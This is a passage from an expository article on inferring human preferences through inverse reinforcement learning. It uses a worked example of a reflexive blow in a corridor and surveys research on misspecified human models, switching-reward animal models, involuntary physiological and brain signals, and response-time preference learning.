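| Cares about his friend but has a strong reflex | 77% | always | −2 | 80% | 77% |
| Is indifferent and has a weak reflex | 21% | half the time | 2 | 80% | 20% |

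This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward function.

A program can allow for uncertainty about the share. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that a reflex governs 95 per cent of the man's responses to a grab and that it governs none. One blow then gives a ratio of 1.9, and three blows give only 2.7, compared with 403 under the standard formula. The ratio grows slowly because repeated blows also make a strong reflex more likely.

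Testing the program's predictions may not expose a mistake either. If people grab the man twice a year, a program that is wrong about both occasions can still predict nearly everything else he does. It can even predict the blows correctly, since all three men in the table strike equally often. Designers who choose between models by predictive accuracy may therefore keep one that is badly wrong about what he wants.

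### Evidence that separates reflexes from choices

Changing the stakes would help distinguish a choice from a reflex, because a reflex that doesn't depend on what the man wants shouldn't depend on the stakes either. Suppose he agrees to pay a fine that makes striking worth 4 less to him. His strike rate then falls to 7 per cent if he was choosing to strike all along, but only to 77 per cent if he is a caring man with a strong reflex (last column of the table).

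Extreme stakes would show exactly how often the reflex governs the man's response. In the original example, if the fine were so large that nobody would choose to strike, he would strike only by reflex, after 76 per cent of grabs. If there were instead a prize so large that anyone would choose to strike, the rate would rise to 81 per cent. The difference means that he chooses his response to 5 per cent of grabs and the reflex governs the other 95 per cent. When the reflex governs, he strikes 80 per cent of the time (76 divided by 95).

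Rawat and Rust report a related 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that respond to its actions in sufficiently different ways. But the proof assumes that agents act to maximise reward. In the corridor, the designer must also assume that the fine changes only the blows the man chooses. Experiments on the hand-blink reflex give reason to doubt this, because the reflex itself changed with the danger to the face.

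The number of grabs needed is a more practical obstacle. Even if the designer knew everything about the reflex, the indifferent man would strike after 80.4 per cent of ordinary grabs and the caring man after 76.6 per cent. An experimenter would need about 900 grabs to have an 80 per cent chance of telling these rates apart.

A warning could make each grab much more informative. If the friend first says "It's only me", and this cuts the reflex's share from 95 to 20 per cent, the indifferent man strikes 86 per cent of the time and the caring man 26 per cent. A single blow then has a likelihood ratio of 3.4. The calculation assumes that the man knows whose hand it is, and the warning gives him good reason to know.

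The blow's timing helps only a little. Suppose 90 per cent of reflex blows start within 300 milliseconds of the grab, compared with 10 per cent of chosen ones. A blow that starts within that time has a ratio of about 1.01, and a later one has a ratio of only about 1.4, because the reflex governs so many more moments that it also produces most of the late blows. If the man had prepared to hit, timing would help even less.

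The man's behaviour after the blow can be better evidence than the blow itself, because he has time to choose how to act. Suppose 90 per cent of caring men apologise at once after hitting a friend, compared with 40 per cent of indifferent men. A caring man is then 2.25 times as likely to apologise as an indifferent man, and an indifferent man is 6 times as likely not to. If the program starts with a 10 per cent probability that the man is indifferent and allows for the reflex, that probability falls to 5 per cent after a blow followed by an apology and rises to 41 per cent after a blow without one. Under the standard formula, it would still be 27 per cent after the apology, because the program gives the blow so much weight.

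An apology takes little effort, so failing to apologise is stronger evidence about the man's values than apologising. Spending the night at the hospital with his friend, or starting to ask people not to approach him from behind, would be better evidence than an apology. If he has hit the same friend several times and apologised each time, another apology adds little, and the program should give more weight to whether he has tried to prevent it from happening again.

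To use any of this behaviour, the program also needs estimates of how often caring and indifferent men behave in each way. These are probably easier to get than an estimate of the reflex's share, because researchers can ask people about their apologies and watch them apologise without having to trigger a reflex by grabbing them.

### How errors about people become errors about rewards

Reflexes are only one way people depart from Boltzmann rationality. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built two others into the planner. Their agent could hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant was open. It could also discount the future so that nearby rewards looked disproportionately attractive. The program inferred these flaws together with the agent's preferences. If the agent set out for a vegetarian café but gave in as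 it passed a doughnut shop, the program could infer that the agent had wanted to eat at the café.

This works because the agent's route still depends on what it wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that some irrationalities make preferences easier to infer, provided that the program models the irrationality correctly. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, an agent that can see only a few steps ahead may head for a small reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. A program that assumes the agent can see both will infer that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one.

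Accounting for a pure reflex can stop the program from giving a blow too much weight, but it cannot make the blow more informative about the person's values.

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so designers need to know how much harm a small error in the model does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to push. A person's behaviour can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the program to infer a reward function far from the true one. Hong and colleagues constructed such a case by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appeared in the data, and they consider an error placed this way unlikely in practice.

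The encouraging result sets a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / k) × D

D measures how far the assumed model is from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person meets. The result applies only if the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the numbers that define the reward function, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount k. The larger k is, the less a given error in the model can affect the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also ran tests in simple grid environments and a lunar-landing game, using simulated biases and data from human players, and found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

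The condition for this limit fails when the reflex is strong. Whatever the man in the corridor wants, his strike rate stays between 76 and 81 per cent, so the curve is nearly flat and in places bends upwards. A small error about the reflex can then reverse the conclusion about his values. Suppose he cares about his friend and, over a very large number of grabs, strikes 76.6 per cent of the time. The program has the right formula and the right share for the reflex, but assumes that the reflex produces a strike 76 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80. To fit his behaviour, the program must then infer that striking is worth 2 more to him than holding back, which makes him look indifferent to his friend.

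The standard formula also has this problem. With no reflex in the model, the same strike rate would imply that striking is worth about 1.2 more to him than holding back.

Other theoretical results are less encouraging than the second result of Hong and colleagues. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors leave the inferred rewards accurate enough for a given purpose. If the purpose is to rank every possible policy correctly, a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β but about nothing else. If the purpose is only to find the best policy, more errors are harmless, as long as the person doesn't take a worse action more often than the best one. The caring man with a strong reflex fails this condition, because he strikes about three times in four although holding back would be better.

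*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for errors in the model of behaviour to be harmless, for three common models. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues may still be right about many ordinary biases, which leave behaviour fairly sensitive to what people want. A strong reflex removes most of that sensitivity, so the corridor calculation supports the more pessimistic view.

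Researchers have not focused on this problem. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

### Models that switch between reward functions

Work on animals has relaxed a different assumption, that a single reward function explains everything an animal does. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes mice in a maze as switching between intentions. One was to explore, and another, labelled "tired", led the mice back to the entrance. A model in which intentions switched suddenly predicted the mice's movements better than one in which rewards changed gradually.

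In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a model called SWIRL. It divides a long recording of an animal's behavior into hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching modes depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been.

Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth. They found three modes, which they interpreted as seeking water, returning to the entrance and exploring. In the exploring mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. This makes sense because mice could get water there at most once every 90 seconds.

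Switching between modes doesn't solve the corridor problem. The man could have one mode for ordinary life and another for the second after a grab, but SWIRL gives every mode a reward function, and Ke and colleagues assumed that the mice acted optimally for whichever one applied. A program built this way would infer that the man briefly wanted to hit his friend, because it can't represent him hitting without wanting to.

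The same difficulty arises with simpler behaviour. In a second experiment, mice wandered around an empty arena, and SWIRL treated each change between nine behaviours, such as grooming, sniffing and pausing, as an action that might be rewarding. Two of its five modes strongly rewarded pausing. The mice may have wanted to rest, but if a noise had made them freeze, a model of this kind could have assigned a high reward to freezing.

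Brain recordings partly support the reward interpretation. The inferred rewards correlated with changes in dopamine, a chemical involved in signalling reward, at 0.40 and 0.48 in two of the five modes and at 0.04 to 0.27 in the other three. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used data from the same arena experiment, found a correlation of about 0.3 between inferred and measured average rewards. These moderate correlations suggest that rewards explain some spontaneous behaviour but may not explain every movement.

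Ke and colleagues also compared SWIRL with older models that have no reward functions and describe each mode only by which behaviour tends to follow another. SWIRL predicted new data from the arena better. This supports using rewards to explain the mice's behaviour as a whole, but a model can combine both kinds of mode. A designer could give most modes a reward function and leave one as a statistical pattern that a sudden touch sets off, much like the reflex controller in the corridor formula.

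The later paper *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) instead describes the behaviour of mice, both in a maze and moving freely, in terms of reusable patterns, or motifs. But its method for recovering rewards is practical only in discrete settings, such as a grid of squares. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. They tested it on a simulated agent that became more likely to abandon its goal each time it ran into a barrier, and the model correctly tracked this increase. On the mouse labyrinth, it predicted new data better than SWIRL (log-likelihood −0.65 versus −0.73, where higher is better).

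Sheng and colleagues' first assumption is still that every step is Boltzmann-rational under one of the reward functions. This seems less reasonable for a startled animal than for the people in another of their data sets, who guided robot arms by remote control. The model divided those recordings into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, most of which an operator would do on purpose.

Their method for assigning each step to a mode would work equally well if one of the modes were a reflex. For each mode, the program multiplies the mode's probability at that moment by the probability that it would produce the observed action, then divides by the sum of these products over all modes. With the corridor figures, the reflex produces 99 per cent of the caring man's blows and 95 per cent of the indifferent man's. But this calculation requires the reflex's share and strike rate, which the program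 cannot learn from grabs that do not vary.

### Whether to count reflexes as choices, model them or discard them

The simplest approach is to treat all behaviour as choice, and it can work well when people have time to choose. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers at Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers who prefer quieter roads usually have time to take them, and a few startled swerves among millions of trips would make little difference to the inferred preferences.

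Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar assumption to learn moral values. They represent each value as a separate reward, infer how heavily each agent weighs it, and restrict their method to agents "whose behaviour is primarily guided by values". They acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that quick intuitions drive most moral judgements, but accept some simplification to build a working system. They tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of choosing a route. Simulated agents have no reflexes unless somebody programs them in, so success in these tests does not show that the method would interpret a startled person correctly.

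In the corridor, treating the blow as a choice is the worst option, because it gives a ratio of 7.4 instead of the correct 1.05. Modelling the reflex would be the best option if the designer understood it well enough. It uses the small amount of evidence in a fast blow and gives more weight to a blow that comes after a warning or after the man has seen his friend's face. With this approach, however, an error of four percentage points can reverse the program's conclusion about the man.

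Discarding the blow is the same as giving it a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. If the true ratio is 1.05, the program loses almost no information by discarding the blow, and it does not need an accurate estimate of the reflex.

The program must discard every moment after a grab, though, including those without a blow. Suppose an indifferent man's friends grab him 100 times, and he strikes 80 times and holds back 20 times. If the program deletes only the 80 blows as reflexes, the standard formula counts each of the 20 remaining occasions as evidence that he cares, with a ratio of 7.4. Together they would make him look devoted to his friends, although the reflex controller may have produced most of his restraint too.

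Until researchers have measured the reflex under different stakes and amounts of warning, the safest policy in the corridor example is to discard only what the man does in the first second or so after an unexpected grab. The program can still learn from a second blow, from whether he apologises, and from how he treats his friend the next day. It would fail to detect that a man had planned the attack if he struck once and then apologised convincingly, unless it had also recorded him waiting in the corridor.

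## Systems that learn from involuntary signals

A program that discards people's reactions in the first second after a surprise loses information they give without effort. Some researchers deliberately record involuntary responses, such as changes in pulse or facial expression, hoping to learn what people would otherwise have to explain. To use these responses, the researchers first have to turn them into a reward.

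### A driver's pulse

When people are startled or afraid, their bodies divert blood away from the fingers, and each pulse in the fingertip becomes smaller. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used this response to train a simulated car. Four licensed drivers each steered through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes while a sensor on one finger recorded their pulse. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse from the driver's view of the maze. The network predicted smaller pulses when the car was close to a wall or turning in a tight space.

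The drivers' part ended there. A program then learned to drive the car using a reward with two parts:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

The program earned the task reward for driving fast, getting far from the start or reaching a goal, depending on the task, and lost 10 points for a crash. The predicted pulse ran from 0 to 1, so the program also earned more reward by staying where a driver's pulse would probably have been large. In all three tasks, the program learned faster with a suitable mixture of the two rewards than with the task reward alone. In the speed task, the network also worked better than a simple formula that rewarded distance from the wall.

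When λ was too low, however, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. The drivers had kept looking for the exit, although all four found the task at least a little stressful. Their pulses contained useful information about danger but not about why anyone would accept some danger, so McDuff and Kapoor had to supply the reason to drive.

### Facial reactions

People's faces react to good events as well as bad ones. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that drove badly. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay rose and fell with the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care how it did. The researchers told them only that they were recording reactions for research, so that no one would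 try to teach the taxi with deliberate facial expressions.

A neural network learned to predict from the video which of the three events had just happened. On recordings it had not seen before, it ranked the events by value better than chance. Six of the researchers tried to do the same from the recordings, with the events disguised, and only one did significantly better than chance.

Ten new people then watched the taxi while a program used their faces to work out which events were good. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by moving at random. The researchers also tried the network on a different task, in which a robot sorted cans from other objects. When they pooled the viewers' reactions, the network's ranking of eight robot movements agreed fairly well with the true ranking (a rank correlation of 0.70).

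These results do not depend on whether anyone chose to smile or frown. The network uses a facial reaction as evidence of something that usually accompanies it, much as a person might use a blush. But to train the network, the researchers had to know what the observers wanted, which they knew because they had set the pay. An observer who finds crashes funny might smile as he loses money. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express frustration, and that people outside the laboratory often attend to something other than the machine.

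### Brain responses to errors

When people notice an error, whether their own or a machine's, their brains involuntarily produce a brief change in voltage called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues used these responses to teach three devices of the kind that might replace a lost movement. The devices tried actions and learned from whether the user's brain had registered a mistake.

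Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used this signal as the only reward. A person made a gesture that meant left, right or forward, and a robot that had not yet learned the gestures tried one of the three movements. The program received 1 point if it detected no error signal and 0 if it did. It classified the brain responses with about 90 per cent accuracy, and the robot learned the gestures from seven people in simulation and seven in a real setting. Each person had a specific movement in mind, so it was clear what counted as an error.

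How close a robot arm should pass to a wine glass is more a matter of taste. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) asked eight people to let go of a joystick whenever they thought the arm would hit the glass. A program learned to recognise their brain activity around those moments. It then weighted each of the arm's paths by 1 minus the probability of an error signal, and an inverse reinforcement learning program used the weighted paths to infer where each person wanted the arm to go. People corrected 60 of 224 movements before this learning and 9 of 336 during it. In a harder task with five other people, corrections fell from 41 in 192 movements to 24 in 320.

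This is the best evidence among these systems that an involuntary signal can help a program learn an individual's preferences. One person's final paths passed closer to the glass than another's, and the learned settings resembled those people had accepted earlier. But the arm followed random paths before the learning began, so any route that kept a sensible distance from the glass might have needed fewer corrections than those did. The program also learned what the brain signal meant from moments when people deliberately let go of the joystick. In a control experiment, the brain activity was similar when someone else held the joystick, but participants still had to say afterwards which paths they had disliked.

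The newest systems attempt harder movements but provide weaker evidence about people. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated arm to move a can past several obstacles. Nobody watched this arm, and the brain signals came from old recordings of 12 people watching a real robot. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of tests with the brain signal and 54 per cent with a detailed reward designed by hand. It never succeeded when the program was rewarded only for finishing and penalised for collisions.

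Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same kind of recordings and trained a similar arm for longer. The arm succeeded in 22 per cent of tests without the brain signal, 37 per cent when the signal had a weight of 0.3, and only 14 per cent at a weight of 0.5. At 0.5, the highest weight, it also had the fewest collisions on average, rather like the car that stayed safe by hardly moving. In the earlier thesis, the best results came from a weight of 0.7. Results varied widely between runs in both studies, so the best weight is uncertain. Because the 12 people never saw either arm, we cannot tell from the improvements what they would have thought of its movements.

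A review of 13 studies of people working with robots, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026), found that all of them took place in laboratories. The error signal weakened in one study when people did mental arithmetic at the same time, and in another when they were bored. A program that rewards the absence of an error signal could therefore treat boredom as approval. Most of the studies produced the signal by making a robot behave unexpectedly, so the signal may also fade as people get used to a robot that always comes too close, even if they still mind. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* describes a 2025 attempt to relate another kind of brain signal to how well a machine is performing. The signals came from fNIRS, which uses light to track blood flow in the brain.

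All these signals helped with tasks whose aims the researchers had set or already knew. A signal can help with such a task without measuring what a person values. Only Batzianoulis and colleagues compared what their system learned with people's own preferences.

### A flinch with only one option

Jeon and colleagues propose a way to interpret behaviour without first matching it to known rewards. They treat it as a choice from a set of options C, even if nobody has listed the options. A second ingredient, the grounding function ψ, translates each option into a path the robot could follow. The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is then

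P(c | r, C) = exp[β r(ψ(c))] / Σ exp[β r(ψ(c′))]

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to the robot's paths.

When someone switches a robot off, the options are to press the switch or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot stopping and staying where it is, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot continuing on its planned path, so the press is evidence that the person prefers the robot to stop. If someone pushes the robot, the options are all the ways they could have moved it, and the grounding function smoothly bends the rest of the robot's path to fit the push.

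Jeon and colleagues apply this even to a person who switches the robot off in a panic, and infer that the robot was about to do something terrible. This inference is often reasonable, because panic does not by itself remove a person's options. Someone who runs across a room to reach a switch, for example, could have run for the door instead.

A flinch is different. Suppose a robot touches a woman from behind and her arm flies out and knocks it away. Suppose also that she could have kept her arm still, and that pushing the robot away is worth 2 more to her than leaving it alone if she dislikes its touch, and 2 less if she does not mind. The push then has a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 in favour of her disliking the touch, as in the standard calculation for the blow in the corridor.

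If she could not have kept her arm still, the set contains only the push. The top and bottom of the formula are then identical, so the probability is 1 whatever she wants, and the push is no evidence of her preferences.

The formula therefore gives a sensible answer for a reflex only if the designer already knows it was a reflex. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an unstated set of options is risky because nobody observes it and the designer may get it wrong. A designer who thinks the two sets are equally likely can average over them, which gives a ratio of about 1.7. Averaging is the same calculation as adding a reflex controller that always produces a push.

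Counting small and large flinches as separate options would not help, because people do not choose the size of a startle. The woman's flinch could still be evidence about her if people who dislike being touched flinch more often, but the formula for choices cannot represent that connection.

### Two meanings of speed

People also reveal something by how long they take to answer, usually without meaning to. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two responses, but a choice alone does not show how strongly the person preferred that response.

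Many psychologists explain the timing of choices with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence for one option or the other builds up until there is enough to decide:

S(t) = vt + B(t)

Here v is how much more the person values option A than option B, and B(t) is random noise. The person picks A if S reaches ½ first and B if it reaches −½ first. The larger v is, the sooner S tends to reach ½. The probability of picking A is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), as under Boltzmann rationality with two options, and the average time to choose is tanh(v/2) / 2v.

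| How much more the person values A (v) | Picks A | Average time (model's units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

Someone with a v of 4 and someone with a v of 8 both pick A almost every time, so their choices hardly distinguish them, but the person with a v of 8 responds about twice as fast. A program can recover v exactly by scoring each choice of A as ½ and each choice of B as −½, then dividing the average score by the average response time.

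Recent machine learning research uses response times to estimate people's preferences. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) assumes that everyone in the data shares one reward function. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the method to other models of decision-making. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is, and notes that people make similar inferences about one another.

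Two papers from May 2026 deal with people who want different things. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses a drift-diffusion model, as Li and colleagues (2024) did. It argues that a program cannot always adapt to a new person from choices alone, but can if it also has response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives each person in the model their own value of v.

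The drift-diffusion model assumes that a person is comparing options, so it would give badly wrong results for a flinch. Suppose one person always flinches 50 milliseconds after a touch and another always picks tea over coffee after 500. Dividing the consistency of each response by the time it took would make the flinch look like a preference ten times as strong, although the person who flinched had no time to compare anything. An extended version of the model allows for non-decision time, which people spend taking in the options, but for a flinch this would have to account for the whole response time.

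A designer could ignore every response faster than about 150 milliseconds. This would exclude the flinch in the corridor but not the slower blow, and it could also exclude a punch the man had prepared.

To tell a fast choice from a fast defence, a researcher also has to measure whether the response changes when its consequences change, as with the fine for hitting a friend. Under the drift-diffusion model, if a fine reduced the value of hitting over holding back from 4 to 1, a man who was choosing would hit less often and take about twice as long to respond. If the blow were a pure reflex, neither its frequency nor its timing should change.

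A trained fighter's punch might also stay just as fast and frequent despite the fine, so a researcher who found no change would not know whether the punch was innate or a habit.
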